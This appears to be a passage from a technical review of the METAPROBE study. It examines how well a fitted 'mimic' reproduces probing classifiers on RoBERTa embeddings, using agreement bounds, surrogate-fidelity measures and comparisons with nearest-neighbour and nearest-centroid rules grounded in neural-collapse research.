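Zhou and Srikumar used interpolated points to fit a separate mimic for each of ten combinations of task and representation. They then ran each mimic on the real test examples for that combination and took the label with the highest probability as its prediction. Besides prepositions and parts of speech, the tasks include TREC, a set of questions labelled by the type of answer they require, with either 6 broad labels or 50 narrow ones.

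The last three columns each show another method's accuracy minus the mimic's, in percentage points. A plus sign means the other method did better. For example, the linear probe's accuracy for the preposition roles with RoBERTa-base is 77.90 + 1.75 = 79.65%.

| Task | RoBERTa | Mimic's accuracy (%) | Linear probe | Nearest neighbour | Average task-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition roles | base | 77.90 | +1.75 | +0.66 | +1.23 |
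| | large | 74.18 | +3.06 | 0.00 | +1.01 |
| Preposition functions | base | 83.15 | +5.69 | +5.03 | +5.14 |
| | large | 82.71 | +3.72 | +1.31 | +3.67 |
| Part-of-speech tags | base | 94.06 | +0.37 | +0.21 | +0.34 |
| | large | 93.85 | −0.37 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| TREC, 6 labels | base | 91.40 | −3.20 | +0.60 | +0.79 |
| | large | 90.80 | −1.20 | −0.20 | −0.43 |
| TREC, 50 labels | base | 84.00 | −7.20 | −7.00 | −0.93 |
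| | large | 81.40 | +1.80 | −3.00 | +1.08 |

The mimic beats the linear probe in four settings and the average task-classifier in three. It is within 1.3 points of the average classifier everywhere except on the preposition functions, where it is well below. Its two largest leads over the linear probe, both on TREC with RoBERTa-base, are less impressive because the probe is weak there, 4.0 points below the average classifier with 6 labels and 6.3 points below with 50.

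Some of the gaps also come from very few examples. The linear probe's lead of 1.75 points on the roles amounts to 8 of the 457 test prepositions, which could easily be chance. Its lead on the functions is larger, at 26 prepositions.

An appendix to the paper lists the task-classifiers' average accuracies with the two TREC tasks swapped. For RoBERTa-base, it gives 83.07% for 6 labels and 92.19% for 50, but the main results imply 92.19% for 6 labels (91.40 + 0.79) and 83.07% for 50 (84.00 − 0.93). The same mismatch appears for RoBERTa-large. The error is almost certainly in the appendix, because choosing among 6 labels is easier than among 50.

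### What accuracy can show about imitation

Zhou and Srikumar expected the linear probe to be more accurate than the mimic in some settings, because the mimic learns from the classifiers' predictions at artificial points rather than from gold labels at real ones. They were surprised that the mimic sometimes matched or beat the probe, and concluded that geometric features can predict the classifiers' predictions. They say they weren't trying to build a better probe and that comparable accuracy was enough for their purpose.

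The mimic gets information about the labels from the clusters' gold labels as well as from the classifiers' predictions, which weakens this argument. The nearest-neighbour baseline, which Zhou and Srikumar describe as relying on the distance to the closest labelled example, uses no classifier's predictions. With RoBERTa-base, it is slightly more accurate than the mimic on the preposition roles, so a method can be accurate on this task without imitating a classifier.

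Good imitation also doesn't require high accuracy. A perfect mimic of a classifier that is 79% accurate gives the wrong label 21% of the time. When a mimic is more accurate than the classifier, as with RoBERTa-base on TREC with 50 labels, its extra correct answers count as imitation errors because they differ from the classifier's outputs.

### The limits on agreement

Suppose a task-classifier labels 362 of the 457 test prepositions correctly, which is about average for the roles. The mimic labels 356 correctly. Agreement is highest if the classifier is right wherever the mimic is right, and the two give the same wrong label wherever both are wrong. They then agree on 451 prepositions and differ on 6. Agreement is lowest if the mimic's 101 errors and the classifier's 95 all fall on different prepositions. The two then agree only on the 261 prepositions that both label correctly.

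For any two accuracies $a$ and $b$, the agreement rate $A$ satisfies

$$a+b-1\;\le\; A\;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

At least one of the two is wrong on at most $(1-a)+(1-b)$ of the examples, so both are right, and therefore agree, on at least $a+b-1$. The lower limit is this value, or zero if it is negative. The upper limit holds because exactly one of them is right on at least $|a-b|$ of the examples, and their labels differ on those examples. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) derives similar limits for how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) states the limits in terms of disagreement.

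The formula also applies to the mimic's average agreement with the 1,010 classifiers if $b$ is their mean accuracy, because the mimic's accuracy is, on average, at least as far from the individual classifiers' accuracies as it is from their mean.

| Task, with RoBERTa-base | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement of the gold labels | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition roles | 57.0% | 79.1% | 98.8% |
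| Preposition functions | 71.4% | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| Part-of-speech tags | 88.5% | 94.4% | 99.7% |
| TREC, 6 labels | 83.6% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| TREC, 50 labels | 67.1% | 83.1% | 99.1% |

The middle column shows the classifiers' average accuracy, which is also how often a predictor that always gave the gold label would agree with them. Such a predictor would never reproduce an error, so 94% agreement on part-of-speech tags would be no evidence that a mimic had learned the classifiers' error patterns.

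The accuracies rule out near-perfect imitation on the preposition functions, where the mimic and an average classifier must differ on at least 5% of the test examples. For the other tasks in the table, the accuracies are consistent with either excellent or poor imitation.

Models with similar accuracy often disagree in practice. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared language models' answers to the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Models of comparable accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. These models were developed separately, so a mimic that learns from the classifiers' predictions should agree with the classifiers more closely than these models agree with each other.

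Yang and Wang also simulated two annotators who labelled patients' records for side effects of a drug, with accuracies of 93.6% and 93.8%. The first mostly missed side effects among treated patients, and the second mostly missed them among untreated patients. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the statistical model, but the first annotator's labels gave an estimate of 0.37 and the second's gave 1.43.

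*METAPROBE* does not report a direct comparison of the mimic's outputs with the classifiers' on the test examples, such as an agreement rate or a divergence. Zhou and Srikumar must have run all 1,010 classifiers on the test sets to compute the average accuracies, so the comparison would have needed almost no extra computation.

### Agreement on labels

Comparing a surrogate's outputs with the original model's is standard practice. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI models, lists it under "output faithfulness" and cites work going back to the 1990s. The simplest measure is the share of examples on which the two give the same top label.

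When a mimic imitates many classifiers, a researcher can compare its label with the majority label or with the label of a randomly chosen classifier. If 60% of the classifiers predict LOCUS for an input and 40% predict CIRCUMSTANCE, a mimic that answers LOCUS matches the majority but only 60% of the individual classifiers, which is the most any answer can match. Agreement with a random classifier therefore has a ceiling, which is the most popular label's share of the classifiers, averaged over inputs. Agreement of 85% is nearly perfect if the ceiling is 86% but mediocre if it is 98%.

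Part of any agreement comes from both models being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors agree on at least 81% of examples. The corresponding figure for the mimic and an average classifier on the preposition roles is 62%. A measure called error consistency adjusts for this:

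$$k=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of examples on which the mimic and the classifier are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For the roles, $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is 0.779 × 0.791 + 0.221 × 0.209 = 0.66. If $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ were 0.90, $k$ would be 0.70.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that error consistency can't be high when the two models being compared differ substantially in accuracy. Given its accuracy on the preposition functions, the mimic could not score above 0.79 however well it imitated the classifiers. Error consistency also counts two different wrong labels as a match, which matters a great deal with 47 labels. Goel and colleagues propose a replacement that counts only matching labels and weights them by the models'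 probabilities.

A more direct check is the share of a classifier's errors on which the mimic gives the same wrong label. A predictor that always gave the gold label would score zero, however high its overall agreement. An average classifier makes about 95 errors on the preposition roles, enough to estimate this share with a standard error of at most about 5 percentage points.

### Agreement on distributions

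Comparing only top labels ignores most of what the mimic predicts. If the classifiers split 60–40 between LOCUS and CIRCUMSTANCE, a mimic that predicts 90–10 matches their top label, while one that predicts 49–51 does not. But the 49–51 prediction is much closer to the classifiers' split, with a far smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from it (the mimic's training loss).

The divergence also has a concrete meaning. Draw one task-classifier at random, see which label it predicts, and charge the mimic $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the mimic gave to that label. The expected charge is

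$$-\sum_y q_y\log p_y \;=\; -\sum_y q_y\log q_y \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(q,p)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the classifiers' predictions. It is 0.67 for a 60–40 split, and no mimic can reduce it. The rest of the loss is the divergence, which a better mimic could lower.

A divergence of 0.1 is still hard to judge on its own. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, compares a surrogate's error with that of an explicit reference predictor. If $D(g,f)$ is the mean squared difference between the probabilities of the surrogate $g$ and the target model $f$, and $r$ is the reference, then

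$$\mathrm{TMS}=1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

The skill is 1 for exact agreement, 0 for a surrogate no better than the reference, and negative for one that is worse.

The same formula works with the average divergence in place of $D$, but the result depends heavily on the reference. Suppose a mimic's average divergence is 0.10. If the reference always predicts the overall label frequencies and has a divergence of 2.00, the mimic's skill is 0.95. If the reference uses only distances to the clusters and has a divergence of 0.12, the mimic's skill is just 0.17. The second reference is the right one for judging whether the merging features help.

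### Faithful but inaccurate surrogates

Research on distillation long judged the small "student" network mainly by its accuracy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues also measured fidelity, which is how closely the student matches the "teacher" network it learns to copy. In one experiment, the student and teacher were the same size and sorted photographs into 100 classes. As the researchers added artificial images to the student's training data, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate. It had been more accurate than the teacher only because it copied the teacher imperfectly. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between students' performance and their agreement with their teachers.

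Stanton and colleagues trained a second student on an independent teacher and measured its agreement with the first teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally well, the agreement comes from having learned the task, not from copying. A similar control for *METAPROBE*'s mimic would be a model with the same 60 features, fitted to the gold labels of held-out embeddings. If this model agreed with the 1,010 classifiers as well as the mimic does, training the mimic on their predictions would not have improved its agreement with them.

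A surrogate can also be faithful and still do badly on the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in those outputs but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78%.

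That last gap is suspiciously large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits scored on the same data, the 11 points between them would be error in the network that a linear correction could remove, raising its score from 87% to 98%. Training is unlikely to leave so much easily corrected error, so the surrogate was probably not the best linear fit to the data used for scoring.

Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices also supports the distinction. Eshbaugh fitted the models to areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both there and in the richest 10%. But its error in predicting prices was 0.20 higher than the network's in the middle group and 0.09 lower in the richest. The difference reversed because the network predicted prices much less accurately in the richest areas.

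### Where the agreement fails

Average agreement can be high even when imitation is poor where it matters most. Burger trained a network on two interlocking crescents of points in the plane and chose 50 locations where the network was almost undecided between the two classes. Around each location, he fitted a logistic model, which has a straight boundary, to the network's outputs at 3,000 random points and tested it on 4,500 new ones.

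| Distance from the chosen location | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill against a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All points | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogate's error near the location it was supposed to explain was twice its overall error. The overall error was lower because most of the test points were farther from that location. The exact ratio depends on this two-dimensional problem and on the choice to study locations near the boundary.

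The same thing could happen with a mimic. If all 1,010 classifiers give a preposition the same label, the mimic may only need to find the obvious cluster. Prepositions on which the classifiers disagree are harder, and if there are few of them, the mimic could fail on them and still have high average agreement.

Burger also found that surrogates with the same fidelity can give different explanations. He used LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, to explain 250 predictions about people in a census dataset. Shuffling some or all of the features in the sampled neighbourhoods changed the most important feature in 16% to 20% of the explanations, while the average error stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Drawing a new random sample without shuffling changed it in 8%. Good agreement would therefore not by itself justify reading the mimic's weights as a description of the classifiers.

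### From outputs to reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, propose a hierarchy of four tests for deciding when one language model can stand in for another:

1. Prediction fidelity compares the two models' outputs.
2. Attribution fidelity compares how the outputs change when the researcher removes part of the input.
3. Mechanistic fidelity compares how the models' internal vectors respond to the same removals, or which parts of the input they attend to.
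4. Cross-level fidelity tests whether one model's internal signals predict the changes in the other's outputs.

The tests covered eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and used yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each score is a squared correlation, so 1 means a perfect linear relation. Across pairs of models, the median score was 0.72 for predictions, 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence, and 0.17 for the effects of removing single words.

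Much of the gap came from agreement on the correct answer. When Chlenski and colleagues analysed "true" and "false" questions separately, prediction fidelity fell to 0.50 and 0.41, close to the attribution scores of 0.43 in both groups. Two models that can tell the two kinds of question apart will have correlated outputs, even if their confidence within each kind is unrelated. A mimic's fidelity should therefore be computed within each gold label, because otherwise it could score highly just by separating TIME prepositions from LOCUS ones.

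The models' average attention to different parts of the input was similar, with a median score of 0.90 across pairs, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in how another's outputs changed when parts of the input were removed. The tests are for models that share a text input, and a mimic has no attention or layers to compare. Attribution fidelity would still be easy to adapt. A researcher could delete "Oct 2007" from the hotel review, recompute the embedding of "in", and check whether the mimic's probabilities shift in the same way as the shares of the 1,010 classifiers. This is harder than predicting a single output because the mimic must predict the effect of a change.

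### What to report

*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) sets a sensible order of work for a model that grades essays: first establish that the surrogate reproduces the scores, then interpret it. Its best surrogate reproduced 81% to 95% of the variance, and the interpretation covers only that part. For a mimic of many classifiers, a report on real test examples should include:

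- agreement with the majority label and with a randomly drawn classifier, next to the highest agreement possible
- the share of the classifiers' errors that the mimic reproduces with the same wrong label
- the average divergence, and the skill relative to a predictor that uses only distances
- the same figures for each gold label, and separately for examples on which the classifiers agree and on which they split
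- the same figures for a control model fitted to gold labels
- the accuracies of the mimic and the classifiers, with the number of test examples

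## Comparing the mimic with simple distance rules

The distances from an embedding to labelled examples are sometimes enough to predict a trained classifier's output, without any fitting to that output. In those cases, Zhou and Srikumar's 60 features and fitted weights can improve the prediction only slightly. Distance rules match the classifier almost perfectly when a network has learned its embeddings from the same labels. RoBERTa learned its embeddings by predicting masked words, and evidence from models of that kind suggests that distance rules match their classifiers less closely.

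### Two rules with nothing to fit

The nearest-neighbour rule predicts that a classifier will give a new embedding the most common gold label among the $k$ closest training examples. With $k=30$, it also gives a distribution: if 18 neighbours are labelled LOCUS and 12 CIRCUMSTANCE, the rule predicts a 60–40 split among the classifiers. A label with only five training examples can never receive more than a sixth of that distribution, so a large $k$ works poorly for rare labels.

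The nearest-centroid rule averages the training embeddings of each label and predicts the label with the closest average. For two centroids $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, the embedding $x$ is closer to $\mu_a$ exactly when

$$(\mu_a-\mu_b)^{\top}x>\tfrac12\left(\lVert\mu_a\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_b\rVert^2\right)$$

The nearest-centroid rule is a linear classifier whose weights come from averaging instead of training. A trained linear classifier can differ from it because training accounts for how much the examples vary in each direction. Suppose TIME has its centroid at (0, 0) and LOCUS at (1, 1), and both labels have a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second. The point (−1.5, 0.9) is closer to the TIME centroid (distance 1.75) than to the LOCUS centroid (distance 2.50). But its second coordinate is nine standard deviations from the TIME average and only one from the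 LOCUS average, so a well-trained classifier would label it LOCUS.

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, measured how often the nearest-neighbour rule gives the same label as an image network. They applied the rule with $k=30$ to the embeddings that enter the network's last layer, across three architectures and three datasets. Agreement on test images rose during training and was higher for deeper networks, approaching 100% for the deepest.

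The agreement did not hold on test images when the networks overfitted. When Cohen and colleagues randomised the training labels, a network could memorise them, and the nearest-neighbour rule matched it closely on the training images, but the divergence between the two rose on test images. SVMs and logistic regression fitted to the same embeddings matched the network more consistently, though not in every case. *METAPROBE*'s task-classifiers probably fit their 4,282 training prepositions almost perfectly but label only 79% of the test prepositions correctly. This is a reason to expect the SVM information in the merging features to be useful where neighbours are not.

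*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) reports a qualitative difference between neural networks and nearest-neighbour models. A nearest-neighbour model is fully determined by its training examples and settings, but networks that differ in initialisation, size or architecture memorise the same data in different ways. A rule that matches one network's labels may therefore still miss the disagreements among 1,010 networks.

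### Neural collapse

An explanation for the close match in image networks comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training networks long after the error on the training images had practically reached zero, and observed four changes in the last layer, which they call neural collapse:

1. The embeddings of each class gather at their class mean.
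2. The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
3. The weight vectors of the final linear classifier line up with the class means.
4. The network's label comes to match the nearest class mean.

To measure the fourth change, Papyan and colleagues computed the class means from the training images and then counted the test images on which the two labels differ:

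$$\text{mismatch}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\text{network's label for }x_i\neq\arg\min_c\lVert h(x_i)-\mu_c\rVert\,\right]$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the last-layer embedding of test image $x_i$. The fidelity of the nearest-centroid rule is one minus the mismatch, and it does not use the test images' gold labels. The mismatch fell towards zero during training across seven datasets and three architectures.

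A low mismatch is weak evidence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the networks labelled at least 99.5% of the test images correctly and any accurate rule would agree with them. ImageNet is a much harder test because the networks' final accuracies there were between 50% and 64%. A predictor that always gave the correct label would disagree with them on at least 36% of the images, and a rule can achieve a mismatch below 36% only by reproducing some of the networks' errors.

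The match follows from the other changes. Let $\mu_G$ be the overall mean. For any embedding $h$,

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2=\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2-2(\mu_c-\mu_G)^{\top}(h-\mu_G)+\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the last term is too if the means are equally far from $\mu_G$. The closest mean is then the one with the largest product $(\mu_c-\mu_G)^{\top}(h-\mu_G)$. When the weights line up with the means, the network's scores rank the classes by this product.

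This holds for every $h$, including test embeddings far from all the means. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that test embeddings do not collapse as training embeddings do, but the nearest-centroid rule can still predict the network's labels if the weights have aligned with the training means.

In a fully collapsed space, the mimic's extra features would be useless. Each cluster would shrink to a single point, so a point's distances to the cluster's nearest example, hull and centroid would be equal. The max-margin hyperplane between two clusters would run midway between their means, so the SVMs behind the merging features would also give the label of the nearest mean. The mimic can improve on distance rules only where the clusters have some spread, as in the earlier example of a point that was closer to one cluster by every distance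 but fitted only the other.

The same measure also works before the last layer. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2022) computed class means at each layer and compared the label of the nearest mean with the network's final label. The two generally agreed more often in deeper layers, both in image networks and in BERT fine-tuned on four language tasks. Each language task had only two labels, so random guessing would match BERT about half the time. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) defines the matching rate for any dataset, including ones the network wasn't trained on. Researchers could therefore compute it for the test prepositions and each of the 1,010 task-classifiers.

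### Why pretrained embeddings keep their spread

Neural collapse happens when a network adjusts its embeddings to separate a particular set of labels. RoBERTa was never trained on preposition roles, and the task-classifiers don't change its embeddings, so nothing pulls the embeddings of TIME prepositions towards a single point.

Even next-word prediction, the task that a language model does train on, violates all four requirements for collapse that Wu and Papyan (2024) list in *Linguistic Collapse*: no more classes than the number of dimensions plus one, equally frequent classes, consistent labels, and training towards zero loss. Their training text, a collection of synthetic children's stories, had 29,233 distinct tokens, while their models had at most 1,024 dimensions. Token frequencies varied enormously. More than half of the text sequences began with "Once upon a time", but a comma followed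 in only three-quarters of those, so the same context had different correct answers. Practical language models are also trained for only a few passes over their text, which is too few to reach zero loss.

Wu and Papyan trained models of up to 205 million parameters and compared each model's predicted token with the nearest class mean. The two agreed far more often than chance, and agreement rose with model size and training. With 29,233 tokens, however, even agreement far above chance can be low. The weights also did not line up better with the class means as the models grew.

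Fine-tuning on a small set of labels may not produce collapse either. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT-base on two text datasets. The training embeddings did not appear to collapse to their class means within the usual number of passes through the data. They measured how widely the embeddings spread around those means, but not how often the nearest-centroid rule disagreed with the models, so the rule could still have predicted many of the models' outputs.

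They also retrained the last layer on fixed embeddings and found that it approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly. Zhou and Srikumar trained their classifiers for at most 50 iterations, so even the linear ones may differ somewhat from the SVMs on which the merging features are based.

The mimic and the nearest-centroid rule also differ in how they handle label frequencies. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that a linear probe on frozen embeddings usually leaves the weight lengths and constants unconstrained. If LOCUS is far more common than CIRCUMSTANCE, training can raise the constant for LOCUS and move the boundary towards CIRCUMSTANCE. Unlike the nearest-centroid rule, the mimic can adjust for this because one of its features is the cluster's share of the training examples.

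The centroid rule can work without full collapse. Only the part of $x$ along $\mu_a-\mu_b$ affects which of the two centroids is closer, so examples can vary widely in other directions without changing the result. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) builds on this point for models that learn without human labels, requiring variation to be small only along the directions that affect the decision. Whether distance rules work on RoBERTa's embeddings therefore depends on the direction of the spread as well as its size.

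### The centroid rule as a stand-in for a trained classifier

*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) reports the most extensive recent measurements, made on frozen embeddings from 36 image, sound and language models. The classes were 1,000 kinds of object for the image models, 310 kinds of sound for the sound models, and 320 words in children's stories for the language models.

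Their rule scores each class by the product $\hat c_\mu^{\top}x$, where $\hat c_\mu$ is the centroid of class $\mu$ rescaled to length 1. It therefore chooses the centroid with the smallest angle to $x$, which may not be the closest one. With centroids at (1, 0) and (0, 3), the point (1, 1.2) is closer to the first but has a smaller angle to the second. When all centroids have the same length, the rule always chooses the closest.

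In an appendix, Avidan and colleagues check whether this rule can stand in for a trained linear classifier. They computed the centroids and trained a multiclass SVM on 90% of the examples, then compared the accuracies of the two on the remaining 10%:

| Type of model | Models | SVM's lead in accuracy | Correlation of accuracies across classes | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 15 | 4.7 points | 0.87 | 95% |
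| Sound | 3 | 8.8 points | 0.82 | 91% |
| Text, guessing masked words | 4 | 12.1 points | 0.58 | 88% |
| Text, predicting the next word | 14 | 6.3 points | 0.76 | 94% |

The last column shows the highest agreement possible given the accuracy gap. Avidan and colleagues do not report the actual agreement, which could be much lower.

The image models fit the account of neural collapse. The three trained on human-labeled ImageNet pictures had the smallest gaps, and for two of them the centroid rule was slightly more accurate than the SVM.

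Results were weakest for the kind of model that Zhou and Srikumar used, and RoBERTa-large had the lowest correlation of all 36 models, at 0.57. Avidan and colleagues leave open what extra structure the SVM uses in these models. Their task also differs from labelling prepositions, because they masked the word to be predicted, while *METAPROBE* uses the embedding of a visible preposition. Still, the low correlation means that the mimic might improve on a centroid rule with RoBERTa's embeddings.

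The centroid rule has one advantage over a trained classifier as a measure of geometry. When labels are shuffled, its accuracy is near chance even on the examples used to compute the centroids, as long as each class has many examples. A linear classifier, by contrast, can often fit shuffled labels perfectly, as Cover's count implies.

### Variation unrelated to the centroids

Spread alone does not explain the centroid rule's errors. Avidan and colleagues measure a class's spread by its radius $R$, which is the root-mean-square distance of its examples from their centroid divided by the centroid's length. Full collapse would give a radius of 0. For RoBERTa-large, the radii ranged from 0.6 to 2.6, so in many classes the examples are further from their centroid than the centroid is from the origin.

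To find out how much damage such a spread should do, Avidan and colleagues first worked out the accuracy for data without any structure. They assume $P$ classes in $N$ dimensions, with centroids in random directions and examples scattered equally in every direction around them. The centroids have length close to $\sqrt N$. The score of an example's own class is then $\sqrt N+Rz$, where $z$ is a standard normal random number. A rival's score has mean 0 and variance $1+R^2$, because the rival centroid overlaps by chance with both the true centroid and the example's deviation from it. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$, the chance of beating all $P-1$ rivals is

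$$\mathrm{Acc}=E_z\big[\Phi(u)^{P-1}\big],\qquad u=\frac{\sqrt N+Rz}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}$$

The main example is DINOv3 7B, an image model with 4,096 dimensions. At its average radius of 1.5, $u$ is about 36 when $z=0$, so errors should almost never occur, even with 1,000 classes. Under the formula, accuracy would fall to about one half only at a radius near 20. The actual radii ranged from 0.4 to 4.3, yet the rule's accuracy was 85.5%.

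Real examples therefore must vary in directions that matter for the decision. To test this, Avidan and colleagues split each example into its class centroid and its deviation from it, $x=c_k+\delta x$, and replaced it with

$$x'=c_k+O_k\,\delta x$$

where $O_k$ is a random rotation, the same for all examples of class $k$. The rotation keeps the centroids, the radii and the distances between examples of the same class. It changes only how the deviations line up with the centroids. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%.

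The score distributions for DINOv3 7B show why. If the true centroid has length 1, an example's score for its own class averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. Its score for the most troublesome rival averages 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the two distributions overlap. A random rotation spreads the example's deviation from its centroid, which has length of about 1.5, over all 4,096 dimensions. Its standard deviation along any one centroid falls to about $1.5/\sqrt{4096}=0.02$, which is so small compared with the gap between the averages that the rival almost never scores higher.

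The same thing happened in the other models for which Avidan and colleagues list results. For RoBERTa-large, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 100%. The rotation can't be used to classify new inputs, because choosing $O_k$ requires the example's gold label. It also identifies the cause of only the centroid rule's errors. A trained classifier may avoid some of these errors and make others.

Variation along the centroids can help as well as harm. When Avidan and colleagues enlarged the deviations of DINOv3 7B until the centroids' contribution became negligible, accuracy levelled off at 39%, compared with 0.1% by chance. The deviations tend to be largest along the true class's centroid, so they affect the correct score most, raising it when they point towards that centroid and lowering it when they point away. After the rotation, the same enlargement reduced accuracy to chance, roughly as the formula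 predicts.

### Why a few rivals are enough

Avidan and colleagues then derived a formula for the accuracy within each class from the sizes of these variations. Leaving out the correlation between the two scores, which their full version includes, the chance that the true class $k$ beats a rival $\mu$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+R\sigma_k z-g_\mu}{R\sigma_\mu}\right)$$

Here $g_\mu$ is the cosine between the two centroids, and $R\sigma_k$ and $R\sigma_\mu$ are the standard deviations of the two scores. The formula multiplies these probabilities over the rivals and averages the product over $z$.

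Most rivals can be left out because each contributes a factor very close to 1. An example whose score for its own class is 0.28, two standard deviations below average, outscores its strongest rival only about half the time. But it loses to a rival whose score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05 only about once in 100 million cases, so hundreds of such rivals would make no visible difference.

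For DINOv3 7B, comparing the true class with just 6 of its 999 rivals gave an accuracy within 3% of the figure for all 999, and using 12 rivals brought it within 2%. On average, a single rival was the strongest competitor for more than half of a class's examples. These rivals often make intuitive sense. For "leopard", they include the snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah.

With 20 rivals per class, the predicted and actual accuracies of the classes had an average correlation of 0.95 across the 36 models, with a typical error of 6 percentage points. These results include a correction for extreme scores, which are more common than a normal distribution implies. Without it, the formula overestimated average accuracy, at 73% against the actual 67%. To correct this, Avidan and colleagues multiplied the radii by one factor per model. They fitted the factor to the same accuracies that the formula predicts,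 but one number can hardly account for the differences among hundreds of classes.

These results lend some support to Zhou and Srikumar's limit of ten clusters. The mimic selects its clusters afresh for each point, so it should need fewer than a fixed list of rivals that has to work for every example in a class. The selection could perhaps be better, though, because the clusters with the closest centres are not always the strongest competitors. Across the 36 models, Avidan and colleagues needed a median of 54 rivals to come within 1% of full accuracy when they ranked rivals by $\sigma_\mu$, but 87 when they ranked them by the cosine between centroids.

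### Accuracy per class and output per example

Predicting that a classifier labels 80% of TIME prepositions correctly is much easier than predicting which ones. Even a perfect forecast of accuracy for every role would leave the individual outputs open. The studies differ in which of the two they achieve:

| Study | What it predicts | Level of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Image networks, from 30 neighbours | Each example |
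| Papyan and colleagues | Image networks, from the nearest class mean | Each example |
| Ben-Shaul and Dekel | Image networks and fine-tuned BERT, from class means at each layer | Each example |
| Wu and Papyan | Language models' next token, from the nearest class mean | Each example |
| Avidan and colleagues, appendix | SVMs on frozen embeddings, from the centroid rule | Accuracy per class |
| Avidan and colleagues, formula | The centroid rule itself, from geometric measurements | Accuracy per class |

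In all four studies that compare individual examples, the network learned its own embeddings for the task. Avidan and colleagues use frozen embeddings, as Zhou and Srikumar do, but compare only accuracies. So none of these studies shows how well a distance rule predicts individual outputs in the setting of *METAPROBE*. Zhou and Srikumar's own comparison with a nearest-neighbour baseline doesn't show this either, because it measures accuracy against the gold labels.

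The missing comparison would take little work. For each of the 457 test prepositions, a researcher could record the majority label of the 1,010 classifiers, the mimic's label and the label of the nearest centroid. Only prepositions that the mimic and the centroid rule label differently can affect which has the higher fidelity. Suppose there are 40 of these, and the mimic matches the majority on 25, the centroid rule on 10 and neither on 5. The mimic's fidelity would then be 3.3 percentage points higher. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

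To allow a fair comparison of distributions, the centroid rule needs one fitted parameter. It could give each label a probability proportional to $e^{-\tau d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the label's centroid and $\tau$, fitted to the same 20,000 interpolated points, controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. If the rule's divergence from the classifiers' distributions on real prepositions were close to that of Zhou and Srikumar's mimic, the merging features would add little to the prediction, however large their weights.

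## Applying one fitted mimic to new tasks and embeddings

Because a mimic uses no coordinates or label names, it can run with the same 60 weights on any labelled set of embeddings. Zhou and Srikumar fitted one mimic to ten settings at once and applied it unchanged to ten others, with new datasets and new language models. In all ten new settings, its accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the average task-classifier's. They conclude that classifiers follow universal geometric patterns, but the experiment covers only English text encoders and classifiers with a single training recipe. Two models can also behave identically while the distances between their embeddings differ, which is a mathematical reason to doubt the conclusion.

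### The transfer test

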